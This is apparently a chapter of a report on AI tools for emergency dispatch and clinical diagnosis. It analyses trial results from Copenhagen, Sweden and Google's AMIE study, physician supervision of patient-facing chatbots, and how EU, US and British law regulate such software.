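Cardiac arrests made up about 66 of every 10,000 calls. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97.4%, the program would produce:

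- True alarms = 0.85 × 66 ≈ 56
- False alarms = (1 − 0.974) × 9,934 ≈ 258

The same calculation for the dispatchers uses their sensitivity of 77.5% and specificity of 99.6%.

| Per 10,000 calls | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected, of 66 | 56 | 51 |
| Arrests missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 258 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 56% |

A dispatcher who trusted every alert would be wrong more than four times out of five, so dispatchers' hesitation was partly reasonable, although it delayed the response for some patients. Raising the program's sensitivity from 85% to 100% would detect 10 more arrests per 10,000 calls, while raising its specificity from 97.4% to 99% would remove about 160 false alarms, and dispatchers might then take the remaining alerts more seriously.

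The researchers estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the randomised calls, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Whether the extra ambulances are worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived and how many other patients would have waited longer, neither of which the trial measured. The main analysis left out the false alarms, so it could not show whether they distracted dispatchers or slowed other calls.

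The servers were too small, and the program was out of service for about a quarter of all calls during the trial, a kind of failure that tests on stored records do not reveal. The researchers found that the outages affected arrests and other calls equally, so the program would have caught only about 64% of all arrests (0.85 × 0.747), fewer than the dispatchers recognised unaided.

### What callers said when the program was wrong

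In *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors reviewed the program's errors. In 31% of the cardiac arrests it missed, the caller had described a completely different condition. In 28%, the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. In 28% of the false alarms, the caller had said the patient was unconscious. Another 13% involved people with irreversible signs of death, so the program had in a sense classified those calls correctly, although a crew could no longer help.

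An LLM would probably interpret many conversations more accurately than the Danish program did, but it would receive the same misleading descriptions. If a caller mistakes gasping for normal breathing, someone has to ask what the breathing looks like, which the Danish program could not do. An LLM could suggest the question to the dispatcher, who would still need time to read the suggestion and a caller able to answer.

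Other services have used similar software on live calls. Lee and colleagues describe an evaluation by Byrsell and colleagues of a system already in operation. The system recognised 86% of cardiac arrests, with a median recognition time of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Neither this comparison of recognition times nor the 85% figure from Copenhagen establishes that patients received CPR sooner.

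### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a program for a different decision: which of several waiting patients should get the next free ambulance. The trial ran in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland between 2021 and 2024. It included only adults whom a dispatch nurse had already given a low-priority ambulance response, because the services normally keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls.

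The program used the nurse's structured questions and free-text notes, and details such as the patient's age. It estimated the chances of four events, including abnormal findings when the crew arrived and admission to hospital or death, and combined the estimates into one risk score. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. The system then marked the patient with the highest score, or showed nothing if the patients were in the control group. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses before deciding.

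The choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, or to one tied for the highest. The score adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low oxygen, which the ambulance crew usually measured.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random (estimated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher without the score | 62.5% |
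| Dispatcher with the score | 68.3% |

The score raised the dispatchers' margin over chance from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points, or about six more correct choices in every 100. Dispatchers chose the patient the program ranked first in 81% of cases when they could see the score and in 54% when they could not. Seeing the score therefore seems to have changed about a quarter of their choices, but many of those changes must have made no difference to the result or made it worse. The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have been correct in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed the program.

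The Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to follow the advice because they had asked for it and had to put one of the patients first anyway. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending two emergency vehicles, and the alerts were usually wrong. An LLM might therefore be easier to introduce for ranking waiting patients than for raising alarms, although the possible benefit to each patient is also smaller.

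The evidence for the improvement is weak. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.63 and a p-value of 0.047. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant. They stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers knew when the score was being withheld, and some may have repeated the comparison to get it. The group with the score had 660 comparisons and the control group had 585, which is consistent with this. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

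The early warning score is also an imperfect standard for heart patients. Someone having a heart attack can have a normal pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and so score lower than a patient with a fever. A second analysis, at one of the two sites, instead used a combination of ambulance findings, treatment, hospital admission and death. The result was similar, with 69.6% correct with the program and 63.0% without it. But the program had an advantage because it had been trained to predict those same events.

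The trial also gives a reason to doubt the paramedic panel whose votes were the reference standard in Shekhar and colleagues' ranking test. The Swedish nurses and dispatchers were also experienced, yet measurements at the scene supported their choices only slightly more often than expected by chance. Their cases were harder, though, because all the patients had already received the same low priority.

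### AMIE before a clinic appointment

Google's AMIE, an LLM, has gone further than the dispatch systems by talking directly to patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. They posted their paper, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October, as Schaekermann announced for Google.

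Patients with an urgent care appointment typed their answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. AMIE then listed possible diagnoses and, if patients asked, next steps to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to interrupt if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became very distressed, faced possible clinical harm from the conversation, or asked to stop. The physician never had to interrupt in the 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same 3 ÷ n rule that applied to ChatGPT's errors on ambulance reports.

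The physicians did not stop any conversations, but the March paper reports that they made three remarks to patients. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. Reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher total. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five conversations in which someone added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

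### How often AMIE's diagnoses agreed

Three physicians read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 55 of 98 cases (56%). A match was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and in its full list of up to seven in 88 (90%). A suggestion counted as a match if it was exact or very close to the final diagnosis.

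The clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient, so the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and it rested on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. Its influence on clinicians could explain the difference, but the conditions diagnosed without a confirming test may also have been easier to diagnose.

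Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing who had written which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE had neither the patients' medical records nor a physical examination. The clinicians had both, and usually AMIE's transcript as well, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working without it.

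Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of visits. The study cannot show whether visits were shorter or care was better, because it had no comparison group of patients who went straight to their appointment. Patients rated AMIE favourably on most questions, but fewer than half were confident that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four questions about empathy and attention to patients' concerns that both groups answered.

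The study was not designed to test emergency triage. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so a patient with an obvious heart attack should never have reached AMIE. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and required participants to use a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60, when heart disease is more common. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues state that AMIE's ability to handle such cases with real patients has not been studied. In the *Lancet* version, which Hits Radio quotes, they conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

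Alphabet funded this study too, and many of the researchers worked for Google. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study could not show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. A physician sat through each conversation and then spoke to the patient, so the arrangement took more of doctors' time than an ordinary appointment.

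### Supervision of other chatbots

Several other LLM systems also talk to patients, usually with lighter supervision, but none of them sends ambulances. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot on the advice line of the health company Alan, where a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's agents do only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and can hand patients over to nurses. In tests of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, staff monitored every reply and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or a sign of immediate danger. In another study, patients gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist, which made the consultations more efficient.

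The evaluations of Mo and Therabot report that clinicians seldom had to intervene. A low intervention rate is reassuring only if the clinicians notice the errors, and the cardiac surgeons who graded models' answers missed some until they saw the reference answers. Corrections also have to arrive in time. A delay of 15 minutes is acceptable for most questions about a rash, but a man with chest pain who has read that it is probably muscular may go to bed before he sees the correction.

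## What the law requires before such tools are used

Brodeur and colleagues designed their study so that a physician watched every AMIE conversation. Outside research, the checks a company must carry out depend mainly on what it intends its software to do. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all start from this intended use, so the same language model can face strict rules for one use and almost none for another.

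### Emergency calls and triage in the EU

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act attaches its heaviest duties to uses it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in its Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI systems for classifying emergency calls, for dispatching ambulances, police or firefighters or setting their priority, and for triaging emergency patients. Services may still use such systems, as the European Emergency Number Association points out in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. But the company that supplies one must:

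- identify and reduce its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- use relevant, representative data and check it for bias
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- tell buyers how accurate the system is and when it is likely to fail
- design it so that a person can override or stop it, and make that person aware of automation bias
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure
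- run a quality management system, assess the product's compliance and register it
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents

The ambulance service or hospital must assign trained people to oversee the system, and it must monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

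None of these duties sets a maximum rate of under-triage. For systems under point 5(d), the supplier checks its own compliance, with no outside examiner. Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, so a program that only transcribes a caller's words might avoid the duties, while one that suggests a priority would not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on how to interpret point 5(d).

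The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation nine days earlier, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For Annex III systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Medical-device law already applies and, unlike the AI Act, requires clinical evidence. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a patient's health to deteriorate seriously, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards,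 an independent organisation called a notified body must certify the device before sale. A chest-pain tool would probably be class IIb or III.

An AI medical device that a notified body must assess is also high-risk under the AI Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* reports that the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. A dispatch model that infers a possible heart attack from a caller's account could fall under both medical device law and the AI Act.

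### Decision support for US doctors

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. The software must meet four conditions:

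1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG waveform.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Time-critical advice fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when action is urgent. Several of its examples come from heart and stroke care.

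| What the software does for a professional | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for heart failure by disease stage and guidelines | Not a device if the professional can review the basis |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
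| Flags a possible heart attack from reported ST changes and cardiac enzymes | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |

The examples don't make clear how to treat a tool that calculates a HEART score. The score predicts events over six weeks, but a doctor uses it to decide whether a patient can go home the same day. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

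### Advice given directly to patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so the FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers a device. Not all of this software is reviewed, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some patient software that it considers low-risk.

A company could also try to present its chatbot as a wellness product. Under *General Wellness* (2026), FDA does not examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot that promotes exercise to reduce the risk of heart disease could qualify. It could also suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, as long as the suggestion did not name a disease or recommend treatment. But someone with crushing chest pain needs to be told that it may be a heart attack and that they should call an ambulance. That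 answer names a disease and prompts a specific medical action, both of which the policy rules out.

General chatbots with a disclaimer are harder to classify. Under federal rules, a product's design and the circumstances of its sale can also be evidence of what its maker intends, so a company's own description, such as OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health, does not decide the matter. An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argues that the disclaimer therefore does not put the product beyond the FDA's reach. OpenAI's account of how physicians shaped the urgency of the product's advice would support that argument.

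In practice, the FDA has not regulated such chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that they did not fall within the agency's purview. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Law360 that it is hard to predict which chatbots might count as devices without clearer federal guidance.

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. Yet in December 2025 UpDoc obtained clearance for a diabetes app that it calls the first cleared software to use patient-facing language models. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan from the patient's doctor. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug-dose calculators,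 which may be why the spokesperson did not count it. A triage product could work the same way, with a model asking the questions and a fixed rule choosing the level of care.

### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency is considering two scales of risk: how directly the software steers or takes an action, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank high, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients are less able to judge an answer, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's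 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency recognises that tools that advise on seeking more urgent care can cause harm through both under-triage and over-triage.

Testing would partly resemble the way doctors qualify. A company would first run standard tests on the finished product, rather than on the underlying model alone. These could include repeated runs, reworded questions and conversations in which an emergency gradually becomes apparent. Such tests could have caught GPT-4's changing triage colours and the failure, found by Srirag and colleagues, to use later evidence. The company would then confirm the results in a more clinical setting, perhaps using past patient records, actors, a prospective study, or a "shadow deployment", in which the product runs alongside live care but does not affect it.

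The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. None of this changes the current rules. The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

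### The British regulator's position

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also define a device by its intended medical purpose, as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. A language model with such a purpose counts as a medical device, as other software would. The UK has no equivalent of Annex III of the EU AI Act, so no UK AI law singles out emergency dispatch.

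The MHRA gave more detail in July 2026, in guidance on voice tools that draft clinical notes and letters. Many of these tools use general-purpose language models. The law firm Bristows summarises the guidance in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)*. A disclaimer does not limit a product's purpose if the company's labelling or marketing contradicts it. Makers should also foresee how people might misuse a flexible model and design against that misuse, even if the product has no medical purpose. The guidance does not cover consumer chatbots, but the MHRA could apply the same reasoning to them.

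A legal test based on the manufacturer's intention fits language models poorly. The MHRA has explored this problem with companies in a programme called AI Airlock, and its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a model's output. In *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the agency says that a model's behaviour can also shift significantly without an explicit design change. A model sold to draft letters could therefore start suggesting diagnoses, even though its maker never intended it to.

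### The same model in three jobs

Suppose a company sells the same language model as a consumer chatbot, a tool that suggests ambulance priorities to dispatchers, and a tool that helps cardiologists with diagnosis and treatment.

| | Consumer chatbot | Dispatcher's aid | Cardiologist's aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Not a device without a medical purpose, but must tell users that it is AI | High-risk AI from December 2027, and also a device if its purpose includes assessing patients' conditions | Device that needs a notified body, with AI Act duties from August 2028 |
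| **US** | Left alone by the FDA in practice, though its legal status is disputed | Probably a device, because the advice is time-critical | Exempt if it meets all four conditions, otherwise generally a device |
| **Great Britain** | Not a device without a medical purpose, but marketing can override a disclaimer | Device if it has a medical purpose | Device |

The rules in all three places are least strict for the consumer chatbot, although its users are the least able to spot a mistake. The dispatcher's aid might also fail the third US condition, because many dispatchers are not health professionals.

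Whether US law treats the cardiologist's aid, AMIE, as a device depends on its design. AMIE read written reports about patients with suspected inherited heart disease, which is usually less urgent than a heart attack. A commercial version might qualify for the exemption if cardiologists could review the basis for its advice. The Stanford trial found that such reports can leave out something important that the original images show. Letting the model read those images could fix this, but it would also make the software a device. A company that wanted to avoid FDA review would therefore have a reason to sell the version that reads only reports.

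### Utah's pilot and lawsuits after release

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state's medical licensing board has questioned whether the programme is legal, according to Law360.

A state could loosen supervision in stages if it wanted to try a chatbot for riskier decisions, such as whether people with possible heart symptoms should seek urgent care. A physician might approve every answer before it is sent for the first 100 users, review answers after they are sent for the next 400, and then check only a sample.

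This invented schedule would be too short. If the system made no dangerous errors with 100 users, the true rate could still be about 3% by the 3 ÷ n rule. With 500 users, it could still be about 0.6%. The number of emergencies matters even more. If one user in 100 had an emergency, the first 500 users would include only about five emergencies, too few to show that the system reliably recognises them.

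Lawsuits can hold a company responsible for a product that no regulator reviewed. Tanatarova describes one attempt, the suit against OpenAI by the Florida man with a blood clot in his lung.

A patient can sue without waiting for the FDA to decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. But courts usually rule long after the harm, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Patients also have to show that the chatbot's advice caused their injury, which would be difficult for someone like the Swiss man who was already looking for a reason to stay home.

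### Whether the rules should be lighter or stricter

Supporters of lighter rules emphasise access and cost. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points to Doctronic's $4 prescription renewals. An earlier Reason article (2025) objects to applying device rules to wellness chatbots, citing an $11,423 annual registration fee and the cost of the required evidence. OpenAI could easily pay the fee, but the cost of the evidence could stop a small company.

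A better argument against requiring a new clinical study for every update is that models change quickly. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device makers, argues that a study before release examines only one fixed version, while continuous monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT Health within months of the Mount Sinai test. If each update had to wait for a new study, patients might be left with an older and less accurate model.

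Those who want stricter rules doubt that companies will monitor their products well enough. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well, and called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The experiments in which doctors accepted faulty advice support their request by showing that a doctor's review is an unreliable safeguard.

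Monitoring after release can replace some testing before it only if somebody finds out what happened to the patients. An ambulance service can link its calls to hospital and death records, and a cardiologist sees many patients again. A chatbot company normally sees only the conversation. If a user dies at home after being falsely reassured, the conversation may look the same as one that a satisfied user ended. The exchange the FDA is considering therefore suits dispatch services and hospitals better than consumer chatbots, unless the companies follow up their users, as Cotte and colleagues did with Ada's patients in Portugal.
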